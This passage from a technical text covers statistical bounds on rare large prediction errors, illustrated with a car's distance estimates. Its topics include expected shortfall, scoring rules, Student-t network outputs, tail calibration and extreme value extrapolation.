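where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the model. It measures flexibility as the largest number of points that the model's regions can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. A single threshold on the error has V = 1, while a neural network can have a very large V.

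The logarithm in the general theorem contains the accepted probability of an unlucky training set, which is set to δ here. If that probability is 5% instead, the first term becomes 3/δ, as in the rule of three. Because of the V/δ term, learning a flexible region for every situation requires more data than calibrating one number.

The theorem covers the worst case over all possible distributions, so a designer who knows something about the distribution may need less data. If the errors follow a power law, for example, the frequencies of 2 m and 4 m errors can be used to estimate the frequency of 40 m errors. The bound then depends on the power law continuing to 40 m, which the same data cannot confirm.

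Not every component has to reach 10⁻⁸ by itself. If two distance sensors each make a dangerous error once in 10,000 estimates, and their errors are independent, both will be dangerously wrong at the same time once in 100 million estimates. Testing each sensor to the 1-in-10,000 level takes about 30,000 independent trials. Cheng and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. For those predictions, they propose contracts that specify what road users may do.

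## The average size of the worst errors

The 99% quantile of the absolute errors does not depend on the size of the errors above it. Suppose two models each make 1,000 predictions, and for both the 990th smallest error is 1.29 m. The ten largest errors range from 1.3 to 1.9 m and average 1.5 m for the first model, but range from 13 to 19 m and average 15 m for the second. Both models have the same bound for a δ of 1%, but the second is far more dangerous in a car following a lorry.

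Expected shortfall is the average size of the errors beyond a given quantile, here 1.5 m for the first model and 15 m for the second. The measure comes from finance, where the quantile is called value at risk. Expected shortfall is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), expected tail loss or tail mean.

### Definition

Let r be the absolute error and q(δ) its 1 − δ quantile. The expected shortfall is the average of all the quantiles from q(δ) outwards:

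ES(δ) = (1/δ) · ∫ q(u) du, for u from 0 to δ.

For a continuous distribution this is the average of r over the errors that exceed q(δ). Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced an equivalent formula in 2000, which most of the methods below use:

ES(δ) = the minimum over c of c + (1/δ) · E[max(r − c, 0)],

where E denotes the average. The expression equals the average pinball loss of c divided by δ, plus the mean absolute error. The mean absolute error does not depend on c, so the best c is the quantile, as it is for the pinball loss.

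### The ratio of shortfall to quantile

Suppose the errors have a power-law tail with index a. Among errors above a high quantile q, the share that also exceeds x is (q/x)^a. Their average is q plus the integral of this share from q to infinity:

ES = q + q/(a − 1) = q · a/(a − 1).

The ratio of expected shortfall to quantile is 1.5 at a tail index of 3 and 2 at a tail index of 2. At an index of 1 or below, the expected shortfall is infinite, although any sample of errors gives a finite estimate. For a normal distribution, the ratio tends to 1 as the quantile rises, because the errors beyond it exceed it by a smaller amount on average.

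The table gives the car's expected shortfall for the three distributions used earlier, all with a σ of 0.5 m. The ratio to the quantile is in brackets.

| δ | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | 99%/1% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.17 m (1.19) | 1.45 m (1.58) | 1.26 m (1.75) |
| 1% | 1.45 m (1.12) | 2.57 m (1.53) | 2.98 m (2.77) |
| 0.1% | 1.78 m (1.08) | 5.62 m (1.51) | 7.31 m (1.25) |
| 1 in a million | 2.54 m (1.04) | 56 m (1.50) | 14.6 m (1.06) |

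Expected shortfall can reveal large errors that a quantile misses. At a δ of 1%, the mixture has a smaller quantile than the normal distribution (1.08 m against 1.29 m) but twice the expected shortfall. The mixture's ratio of expected shortfall to quantile falls towards 1 at smaller δ because its extreme tail is Gaussian.

### What it limits

Expected shortfall is never smaller than the quantile, so the probability that an error exceeds the shortfall is at most δ. The shortfall is therefore a valid error bound, though larger than necessary. At a δ of 1%, the Student-t errors in the table have a shortfall of 2.57 m, and only 0.3% of them exceed it.

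The expected shortfall is only the average size of the errors that exceed the quantile. It does not limit the largest error or how often errors exceed the quantile, which is fixed by the choice of δ. If the quantile is 1.29 m and the expected shortfall is 1.45 m, the values for normal errors, a 20 m error can still occur once in about 12,000 predictions, or every 20 minutes, provided most exceedances are barely larger than 1.29 m.

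### Coherence

The main theoretical argument for expected shortfall is that it is coherent. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) lists the four properties a coherent measure must have. It never falls when every loss grows, rises by the same constant when every loss rises by a constant, and doubles when every loss doubles. The fourth property is subadditivity, which means that the risk of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their risks.

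Quantiles lack the last property. Suppose the car wants to move into a gap between two vehicles in the next lane, and adds its distances to both to find the length of the gap. Each distance is exact except for an independent 0.8% chance of a 20 m overestimate. The 99% quantile of each error is zero, but the sum is wrong by at least 20 m about 1.6% of the time, so its 99% quantile is 20 m. At a δ of 1%, the expected shortfall is 16 m for each distance and 20.1 m for the sum, which is well below the 32 m total of the two separate shortfalls.

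An engineer can therefore add the expected shortfalls of several components and get a safe figure for the total, however the errors depend on each other. This advantage over quantiles is smaller when the errors are independent and have a power-law tail with index a. Far into the tail, the sum of two such errors exceeds a given level about twice as often as one error does, so its quantile is about 2^(1/a) times that of one error. When a is 3, this factor is 1.26, which is less than 2, so adding the two quantiles is also safe.

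### Scoring and testing shortfall forecasts

A statistic is elicitable if some scoring rule has its lowest average at the correct value. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and pinball loss is one for a quantile. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) recounts Gneiting's proof that no such rule exists for expected shortfall.

Suppose every error in town is 2 m, while on motorways 0.5% of errors are 4 m and the rest are zero. The expected shortfall at a δ of 1% is 2 m in both places. A scoring rule whose average is lowest at 2 m in each place would also have its lowest average at 2 m for a car that drives half the time in each. But the worst 1% of that car's errors consist of 0.25% at 4 m and 0.75% at 2 m, so its expected shortfall is 2.5 m. No scoring rule can therefore have its lowest average at the expected shortfall in all three cases.

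So nobody can train a network on expected shortfall alone, or rank models by an average score for it. The remedy is to score it together with the quantile. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of suitable rules. For a stated quantile B and shortfall S, one of them is

pinball loss of B + exp(−S) · (B + max(r − B, 0)/δ − S − 1).

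For any fixed B, the average is lowest when S equals B plus the average excess divided by δ. With the correct B, this S is the expected shortfall. Several other rules are equally valid but can rank imperfect models differently.

A stated shortfall can be checked without elicitability, but Fissler and colleagues argue that such checks can accept a poor model. They simulated 250 daily outcomes whose mean changed each day. One forecasting method used each day's mean, and the other used only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests accepted the second method because its forecasts were correct on average. A comparative test of quantile and shortfall together showed the first method to be superior in 87% of 10,000 runs. A car's error model that gives the same shortfall for fog and clear weather would pass a traditional test in the same way.

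*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests the shortfall implicitly, and more simply, by testing several quantiles at once. This works less well if much of the shortfall lies beyond the highest quantile tested. For Student-t errors with ν = 3, the largest 0.1% of errors contribute 22% of the expected shortfall at δ = 1%.

In practice, this average is hard to estimate precisely because it depends on few errors. With 1,000 independent errors and δ at 1%, the estimate averages only the ten largest. It is typically off by about 5% if the errors are normal and about 22% if they follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3. In the Student-t case, the estimated quantile is typically off by half as much, 11%. At a tail index of 2 or below, the estimated average has infinite variance. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, note that guarantees for an estimated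 quantile are easier to obtain and need no assumption about the tail.

### An early test on neural networks

In their 2020 paper on Wasserstein dropout, Sicking and colleagues used expected shortfall to measure how badly a model's σ can fail. They took the absolute normalised residuals on a test set and averaged those above the 99% quantile. For a standard normal distribution, this average is 2.89.

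The comparison covers the three methods with the best average calibration: Wasserstein dropout, ensembles of networks with variance outputs, and Monte Carlo dropout on a network with a variance output. Each method produced 110 trained models on 15 data sets. Some tests sorted the data by the true value, or along the direction in which the inputs vary most, then held out a tenth of that range from training and tested on it. The table gives the mean over the models, with the maximum in brackets.

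| Test data | Wasserstein dropout | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 4.68 (8.86) | 7.77 (31.1) | 6.24 (91.8) |
| Missing range of inputs | 5.93 (18.4) | 9.78 (64.1) | 8.62 (93.5) |
| Missing range of true values | 7.28 (93.6) | 86.8 (2,268) | 44.0 (1,224) |

None of the methods came near the ideal, even on data similar to the training set. If the car's σ of 0.5 m were as unreliable as the average ensemble's, its worst 1% of errors would average 3.9 m instead of 1.45 m. The large normalised residuals mostly came from large errors, not from small errors with an even smaller σ.

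The maxima need some caution, since the worst 1% of 500 predictions is only five. The measure also doesn't distinguish heavy tails from a σ that is too small. Normal errors would also score 4.68 if σ were uniformly 1.6 times too small. Dividing by the 99% quantile of the same residuals would cancel a uniform error in σ and isolate the shape of the tail.

Sicking and colleagues also trained the SqueezeDet object detector on KITTI. The tail measure on test images, averaged over the four box coordinates, was 42.1 with Monte Carlo dropout and 18.2 with Wasserstein dropout, although the typical errors in pixels were almost the same.

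### Guarantees when errors have a known maximum

An estimate of the expected shortfall from held-out data can be too low by chance, so several methods add a margin that makes it an upper bound with a stated confidence. Most of these methods need a number b that no error can exceed. Without such a limit or some other assumption about the tail, a very rare, enormous error could make the expected shortfall arbitrarily large without appearing in the data.

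Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a bound of this type, which they show to be equivalent to an earlier result from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. Let β be the accepted probability that the bound is too low, and let ε = √(ln(1/β)/2n) for n independent errors. With probability at least 1 − β, the true share of errors below any level is at most ε lower than the observed share. In the worst case, a share ε of all errors has the maximum size b, which gives

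ES(δ) ≤ (1 − ε/δ) · (estimated ES at δ − ε) + (ε/δ) · b.

If ε is at least δ, the bound is b. For the car, b is the sensor's 200 m range. With δ at 1% and β at 5%, a sample of fewer than about 15,000 errors gives a bound of 200 m. A million normally distributed errors give a bound of about 26 m, although the true value is 1.45 m.

The same formula can bound real errors using simulated ones, with ε as the largest difference between the two distributions. If ε is half a percentage point, the bound at a δ of 1% is over 100 m.

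Much of this margin comes from using the same ε everywhere, although the observed shares are far more precise in the tail. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, use a version of the Berk–Jones statistic, which takes this into account. They tested it on a network that lists the objects in COCO photographs, with a loss between 0 and 1. For the average loss of the worst 10%, their method gave an upper bound of 0.419, and the actual value was 0.207. A method with a uniform ε gave a bound of 0.971, with an actual value of 0.228.

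Some margin is unavoidable if the only assumption is a maximum error. If a sample of 10,000 errors contains none of 200 m, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3 in 10,000 on the frequency of such errors. At that frequency, they would add 6 m to the expected shortfall at a δ of 1%.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction. Its method adjusts how cautiously a system acts until the expected shortfall of its losses is below a target. In effect, it adds one imaginary loss of the maximum size to the calibration set. For the car, this raises the estimated expected shortfall by about 2 m with 10,000 examples and 2 cm with a million. The examples must be exchangeable, and each loss must change in one direction as the system becomes less cautious.

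Two related methods come from work on language models, where the losses are harmfulness ratings with a fixed maximum. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes a margin by treating the estimated shortfall as normally distributed. Its main guarantee holds only as the number of examples grows without limit, and the normal approximation is least reliable when a few large losses dominate.

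*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the data come from a fixed distribution. Its method adjusts the system after every loss and keeps the shortfall of the losses so far below the target plus a gap that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, even if an adversary chooses the losses within their limits. At a δ of 1%, however, the constants in the proof make the gap larger than the whole range of possible losses until about 6.5 million steps, or about a week of continuous driving at ten steps a second. The method may do much better in practice.

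### Guarantees for heavy tails without a maximum

Prashanth and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the average of r^p, for some p between 1 and 2, instead of a maximum value of r. Their estimator discards values above a threshold that rises slowly with the number of observations, so a single huge error cannot dominate the estimate.

Mulumudi and colleagues use the same kind of assumption. If the average of r^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1, they bound the gap between the estimated and true shortfall by

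(2/δ) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (ln(2/β)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

They prove that no method can improve on this dependence on n without stronger assumptions. For the car, if λ = 1, M = σ² = 0.25 m², δ = 1% and β = 5%, the gap is at most 1.9 m for 10,000 errors and 0.19 m for a million. Because the bound contains the factor 1/δ, making δ ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many errors to keep the same bound. With λ = 0.5, which allows heavier tails, it requires a thousand times as many.

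These margins are small because the assumption already rules out frequent large errors. If the mean squared error is 0.25 m², errors of 200 m or more can occur in at most one in 160,000 predictions on average. But the designer must know M in advance, and estimating it from test errors is as unreliable as estimating σ.

Mulumudi and colleagues extend the result to successive errors that depend on each other, provided the dependence fades fast enough. This extension requires more data by a logarithmic factor. They also show that heavy tails can make the choice between models unstable. Even when one model clearly has the lowest true shortfall, a single extreme observation can make another look better, and the probability of that happening falls only as a power of the sample size.

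## Predicting heavy-tailed distributions instead of Gaussians

A predicted distribution gives the quantile and expected shortfall of the errors at every δ, rather than at one chosen δ, provided its tail is right. A network with a mean and a variance output, like Nix and Weigend's, always predicts a normal distribution, so for heavy-tailed errors its bound at a small δ is too low even when σ is correct. One remedy is to predict a distribution whose tail the network can adjust.

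### A network with three outputs

A Student-t distribution has a location μ, a width s and ν degrees of freedom. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, gives the network one output for each. The raw outputs o₁, o₂ and o₃ can be any real numbers, so the network converts them:

μ = o₁, s = exp(o₂), ν = 1 + ln(1 + exp(o₃)).

This keeps s positive and ν above 1, so that the distribution has a mean. In *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules*, Scarpa, Kusmenko and colleagues (2026) keep ν above 2, so that the variance is also finite. Either limit is also an assumption about the errors, because the network cannot predict a tail heavier than the limit allows, even if the data have one.

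Training minimises the negative log-likelihood. With e = y − μ, the losses for one example are, apart from constants,

Gaussian: ln σ + e²/(2σ²)

Student-t: ln s + ((ν + 1)/2) · ln(1 + e²/(νs²)) + ½ ln ν + ln Γ(ν/2) − ln Γ((ν + 1)/2).

For large ν, the first logarithm containing e is close to e²/(νs²), and the second loss approaches the first. The error bound is s times a quantile of the standard Student-t distribution. If the car's network outputs ν = 3 and s = 0.289 m (equivalent to σ = 0.5 m), the bound is 1.69 m for δ = 1% and 3.73 m for δ = 0.1%.

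### The pull of a large error

The derivative of the loss with respect to μ measures how strongly one error pulls the prediction towards the true value. Its size is |e|/σ² for the Gaussian and (ν + 1)|e|/(νs² + e²) for the Student-t. The table gives both for the car.

| Error | Gaussian pull | Student-t pull, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 m | 2 | 4 |
| 1 m | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2 m | 8 | 1.9 |
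| 5 m | 20 | 0.8 |
| 20 m | 80 | 0.2 |

Under a Gaussian likelihood, an error's influence on the prediction grows in proportion to its size. Under a Student-t likelihood, the influence peaks at an error of s√ν, here 0.5 m, and then declines, so an error of 20 m has about as much influence as an error of 1 cm.

The stated width behaves similarly. Under the Gaussian loss, it takes 1,599 perfect predictions to cancel the upward push of one 20 m error on ln σ, whereas three are enough to cancel an error of any size under the Student-t loss with ν = 3. Large errors mainly push ν down, which makes the stated tail heavier, and this push grows with the logarithm of the error's size.

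A network can therefore learn to describe its large errors without learning to avoid them. If the recorded distance belongs to the wrong vehicle, that is the right outcome, because no better prediction would remove the error. But if the label is correct and the network misjudges the distance to motorcycles at night by 5 m, the pull towards the right answer is 25 times weaker than under the Gaussian loss. The bound may still be valid, but it must cover errors that training could have reduced. A Gaussian network can also weaken the pull by predicting a large σ for motorcycles at night, but because of the ln σ term, this raises the overall loss unless most errors there are large.

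Scarpa and colleagues estimate how much of its life a power module has used up. These modules switch the current in an electric car's inverter. The largest errors occur when one of a module's bond wires comes loose, which happened at least once in 19 of 24 test modules. Scarpa and colleagues chose the Student-t partly because these errors would destabilise training with a squared loss. But the modules wear out mainly because their bond wires come loose, so the Student-t loss gives less weight to the events that an engineer wants to predict.

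### Laplace, mixture and evidential outputs

With a Laplace output of width b, the loss is ln b + |e|/b, and every error has the same pull, 1/b, which is 2.8 for the car. The tail is exponential and the bound is b · ln(1/δ), or 4.9σ for a δ of 0.1% and 9.8σ for one in a million. The one-in-a-million bound is twice the Gaussian one, but only about an eighth of the bound for Student-t errors with ν = 3.

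A Gaussian mixture output gives a weight, a mean and a σ for each of several normal components. It can represent two possible futures, such as braking and not braking, which a single Student-t cannot. Like the contaminated normal distribution, it can include a wide component, but its extreme tail is still Gaussian. If the wide component has a weight of 1%, only about one training error in a hundred helps determine its width. In Cheng and colleagues' motorway data, mixtures did no better than one normal distribution at low δ.

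Deep evidential regression treats the mean and variance of a normal distribution as unknown, and its network outputs four numbers that describe the uncertainty about them. The variance has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape α and scale β. Given the variance, the mean is normal around a predicted value, with a variance κ times smaller. As in the variance mixture described earlier, averaging gives a Student-t distribution, here with ν = 2α and

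s² = β(1 + κ)/(κα).

The method also gives separate estimates of noise, β/(α − 1), and model uncertainty, β/(κ(α − 1)). However, the likelihood depends on β and κ only through β(1 + κ)/κ, so many splits between the two fit the data equally well. Which split the model learns depends on a penalty added to the training loss.

### Experiments with Student-t outputs

Most of the evidence for Student-t outputs concerns their average fit. Pourkamali-Anaraki compared small networks that output a Student-t distribution, a Gaussian distribution or two quantiles, and measured the coverage and width of their 90% intervals. On artificial data in which a tenth of the points had extra noise, the Student-t and Gaussian intervals both covered 95% of the test points, but the Student-t intervals were 19% narrower.

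The difference was far larger on 10,000 records of student performance, with scores from 10 to 100. The Student-t intervals averaged 6.7 to 6.8 points wide, with coverage close to 90%, while the Gaussian intervals averaged 150 to 195 points. Tail shape cannot explain this gap. Scores in this range have a standard deviation of at most 45, so even a normal distribution that ignored the inputs would need an interval of at most 148 points. The Gaussian networks evidently failed to train properly, so quantile networks are a fairer comparison. With 8 hidden units, their intervals averaged 10.1 points, but with 128 units they averaged 6.8 points at 89.6% coverage, compared with 6.7 points at 90.1% for the Student-t. The experiments did not test a δ below 10%.

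In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) tried the Student-t in Bayesian neural networks. Each input passes through the network several times with randomly drawn weights. The mean and standard deviation of the results set the location and width, so the network does not output a width itself. They fixed the degrees of freedom at 5. They trained nine network shapes on each of two real data sets, one on power plant output and the other on German electricity demand, with 30 random starts per configuration.

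The Student-t gave a significantly lower mean absolute error than the Gaussian in all 18 settings, and a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of the whole predicted distribution, in 17. Calibration plots barely changed. For mean squared error, which depends much more on the largest errors, the Student-t was better in 11 settings and the Gaussian in three, with no significant difference in the other four. One would expect this pattern if training with a Student-t improves ordinary predictions and gives less weight to the worst ones.

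The method also helped when the noise did not follow a Student-t distribution. On artificial one-dimensional data with normal noise, the Gaussian was usually better with 300 examples, but the Student-t did as well or better with 3,000 or 30,000. Hsia and colleagues therefore recommend the Student-t as a default, but this recommendation concerns typical accuracy, and their choice of ν has little to do with the tail. They rejected ν = 2 because its CRPS was about 30 times worse than with ν = 5. But their formula for the width contains the factor √((ν − 2)/ν), which is zero at ν = 2, leaving only a constant of 0.00001. The test therefore gives no information about heavy tails, and they tried no value between 2 and 5.

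A wrong ν is hard to notice in such experiments. If a model uses ν = 5 with the correct σ, but the errors have ν = 3, its 95% intervals cover 96% of the errors, which looks slightly cautious. Yet the errors exceed its one-in-a-million bound about 40 times as often as they should.

Scarpa and colleagues let the network set ν, and its median was between 5.0 and 6.6. The heavy tail did not make up for poor inputs. The 95% intervals contained 88.3% of the true values when the network received only the current and voltage, and 96.6% when it also received the module's accumulated thermal stress. The study checked coverage only at the 68% and 95% levels and did not compare the results with those from a Gaussian output.

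Klushyn and colleagues came closest to testing the tail in their work on predicting the positions of body joints. They kept the trained network fixed, so its predicted positions did not change, and trained additional outputs to predict the uncertainty of each joint. They then used held-out data to fit a scaling factor and a value of the Student-t parameter ν for each type of joint. Because the Student-t likelihood is used only after the positions are final, it cannot weaken the correction of large errors.

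Across four networks, the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over levels from 1% to 99%, was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points with a Student-t distribution and 5.5 to 6.6 with a rescaled normal distribution. In one network, rescaling the normal distribution brought the stated variances closer to the squared errors but widened the coverage gap from 2.5 to 6.0 points. Plots of the ranked errors against the predicted quantiles showed that the Student-t also fit closely in the tail. However, those errors exclude the worst matches, so the fit does not extend to the largest errors the system makes.

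### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted distribution and the value that occurred, with lower numbers better. It is proper if no forecast has a better average score than the true distribution. The negative log-likelihood is one proper rule. CRPS is another:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the predicted probability of a value up to z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the true value y is at most z and 0 otherwise. CRPS has the same units as y, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

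If the true distribution is G, the average CRPS of F exceeds the best possible value by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. In the tail, F and G are both close to 0 or both close to 1, and squaring makes their small differences negligible. Suppose the car's errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, and a model matches this distribution perfectly up to 3.73 m but assigns zero probability to larger errors. These larger errors occur every 100 seconds on average, yet the model's average CRPS is less than a thousandth of a millimetre above the optimum of about 24 cm.

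The log-likelihood would penalize this forecast without limit, because the forecast gives zero probability to errors that occur. But the penalty for a tail that is too heavy can be tiny. If the true errors are normal and the forecast mixes 99.9% of that normal distribution with 0.1% of a Student-t with ν = 3, the average log-likelihood worsens by at most 0.001, while the bound for δ = 10⁻⁸ rises from 2.9 m to 17 m.

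Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper scoring rule has this weakness. Let S(A, B) be the average score of forecast A when the true values follow B, and assume that all these averages are finite. Take the true distribution G and any other distribution F, and mix them as H = λF + (1 − λ)G. Then

S(H, G) − S(G, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) · (S(G, F) − S(F, F)).

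The proof starts with the case where the true values follow H. Because the rule is proper, H then scores at least as well as G on average. A share λ of the values comes from F, and on those H can do no better than F itself. H's gain over G on that share is therefore at most λ · (S(G, F) − S(F, F)), which limits how much worse H can score than G on the other values.

As λ approaches zero, so does the difference in scores. But if F has a power-law tail and G a lighter one, the mixture has F's tail index for every positive λ. Two forecasts can therefore have nearly identical average scores and very different tail indices.

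For the same reason, no scoring rule has its lowest average at the correct tail index. Expected shortfall has the same problem, but scoring it together with a quantile solves it. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, scoring the tail index together with any finite set of other statistics does not solve the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) add in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together does not help either.

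These results concern the limit of ever larger errors. At a fixed δ, the pinball loss still identifies the correct quantile, given enough data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, with two conditions on the values above a high threshold t. The first concerns occurrence: the share of values above t should equal the average predicted probability of exceeding it. The second concerns severity. For each value y above t, compute

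(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

This is the predicted probability that a value is at most y, given that it exceeds t. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as t rises, though in practice tests use a few fixed thresholds.

Suppose the car's model assumes normal errors with a σ of 0.5 m, but the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and the same σ. Of 10,000 errors, the model predicts that 100 will be larger than 1.29 m, and that half of those will be larger than 1.40 m. About 210 errors exceed 1.29 m, so the model underestimates the occurrence of large errors. About 166 of these, or 79% instead of half, also exceed 1.40 m, so it underestimates their severity as well.

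A model can pass one condition and fail the other. For example, if the car's stated σ has the right distribution over a year but is unrelated to the actual conditions, the average predicted probability of exceeding any threshold is correct. But the largest errors occur mostly where the true σ is large, and the stated σ is usually smaller there, so the errors exceed the threshold by more than predicted. Ordinary calibration over all values does not imply tail calibration either.

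Allen and colleagues applied the test to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rainfall at 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model that differed mainly in the assumed distribution. One used the logistic distribution, whose tail is exponential, and the other used the generalised extreme value distribution, whose tail can be a power law. The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better, but their tails were clearly too light. The generalised extreme value forecasts were much closer to tail calibration, although statistical tests still rejected the calibration of their severity at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm, but not at 15 mm.

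### Training for a calibrated tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, studied forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 m/s, about the 97.5% quantile, as extreme. They trained the same neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and were all well calibrated overall. In the tail, some were reasonably calibrated and others severely miscalibrated, so selecting a network by CRPS would in effect have left its tail calibration to chance.

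Wessel and colleagues then changed the training loss in two ways. The first adds a penalty for tail miscalibration, which measures the average departure from the occurrence and severity conditions combined. The second adds a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the integral above 12.5 m/s. They tested each change on a linear model and a neural network that both predict a normal distribution cut off at zero, and on a generative network that produces random samples. The table shows the change relative to training with CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

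| Model | Addition to the loss | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | CRPS above threshold | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | CRPS above threshold | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | CRPS above threshold | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

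The 187% loss looks worse than it is because the linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. The tail penalty helped the neural networks little on average. It improved those with the worst tails but slightly harmed some that were already good. Adding the CRPS above the threshold gave a more consistent improvement, with a much smaller loss of overall calibration.

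Part of the trade-off probably comes from the assumed distribution. A truncated normal distribution has no separate parameter for its tail, so the linear model and the neural network can correct the tail only by shifting or widening the whole distribution. In the rainfall study, the distribution with an adjustable tail was calibrated overall and nearly calibrated in the tail without any penalty. This suggests choosing a suitable distribution first and adding a penalty only if its tail is still wrong.

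Wessel and colleagues could not use much higher thresholds because they had too few observations. The same limit applies to the car. Checking severity above the 99.9% quantile with 100 exceedances requires 100,000 independent errors, or about 12 days of driving at one error every ten seconds. Even then, the largest exceedance will typically lie near the 1-in-100,000 level, and the check cannot detect a mistake in the tail beyond that level.

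## Extrapolating beyond the largest observed error

Conformal prediction gives no finite bound when δ is below 1/(n + 1), so 10,000 recorded errors are too few for a δ of one in a million. Extreme value theory can give one. It uses the largest recorded errors to estimate how fast the tail falls, and assumes that the tail keeps falling in the same way beyond them.

### The limit law for large errors

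Choose a threshold u, and for every error e larger than u in absolute value, record the excess |e| − u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, describes these excesses as u rises. For most distributions there are a shape ξ and a scale s(u) for which

P(|e| − u > s(u) · x, given that |e| > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

as u approaches the largest possible error, which may be infinite. The right-hand side is the tail of the generalised Pareto distribution. At ξ = 0 it becomes exp(−x), and it is zero wherever 1 + ξx is negative.

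Excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a single two-parameter family of distributions, whatever the middle of the error distribution looks like. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem, which similarly gives one family of distributions for sums.

For an exact power law with tail index a, the theorem holds at every threshold. Among errors above u, the share that exceeds u + z is ((u + z)/u)^(−a) = (1 + z/u)^(−a). This is a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 1/a and s = u/a.

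The shape ξ determines how the tail behaves at large errors. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ, so Student-t errors with ν = 3 have ξ = 1/3. If ξ is negative, the errors have a maximum at u + s/|ξ|. Normal and Laplace errors have ξ = 0. So do log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so an estimate of ξ near zero does not prove that a tail is light. The theorem fails for some distributions, such as those whose tails fall as slowly as 1/ln x.

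### From a fitted tail to a bound

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and record the share p of errors above it.
2. Fit ξ and s to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood.
3. Set p · (1 + ξ(B − u)/s)^(−1/ξ) equal to δ and solve for the bound B.

The result is

B = u + (s/ξ) · [(p/δ)^ξ − 1],

or u + s · ln(p/δ) when ξ is zero.

Suppose 5% of the car's distance errors exceed 1 m and the fitted scale is 0.3 m. The table gives the bound for different values of ξ.

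| ξ | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1 in 10,000 | δ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.4 m | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | 2.3 m |
| 0 | 1.5 m | 2.2 m | 2.9 m | 4.2 m |
| 0.1 | 1.5 m | 2.4 m | 3.6 m | 6.9 m |
| 0.3 | 1.6 m | 3.2 m | 6.5 m | 26 m |
| 0.5 | 1.7 m | 4.6 m | 13.8 m | 135 m |

At a δ of 1%, where there are data, the five bounds differ by about 0.3 m. At a δ of 0.01%, the largest is almost seven times the smallest, so the bound depends mainly on a parameter that is hard to estimate from the bulk of the data.

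The estimate of ξ uses only the errors above the threshold. With k such errors, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. A test set of 1,000 errors has 50 above 1 m, so an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.66. With a test set of 10,000 errors, the interval is from 0.19 to 0.41. The standard error of the 6.5 m bound is about 3.4 m with the smaller test set and 1.1 m with the larger one.

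These figures assume independent errors. If each wrong match produces ten large errors in a row, 50 exceedances may come from only five separate events, which would make the true uncertainty about three times as large. A common remedy is to keep only the largest error from each run.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more data but can bias the estimate, because the theorem holds only in the limit of high thresholds and the excesses may not yet follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A higher threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer exceedances, which makes the estimate noisier.

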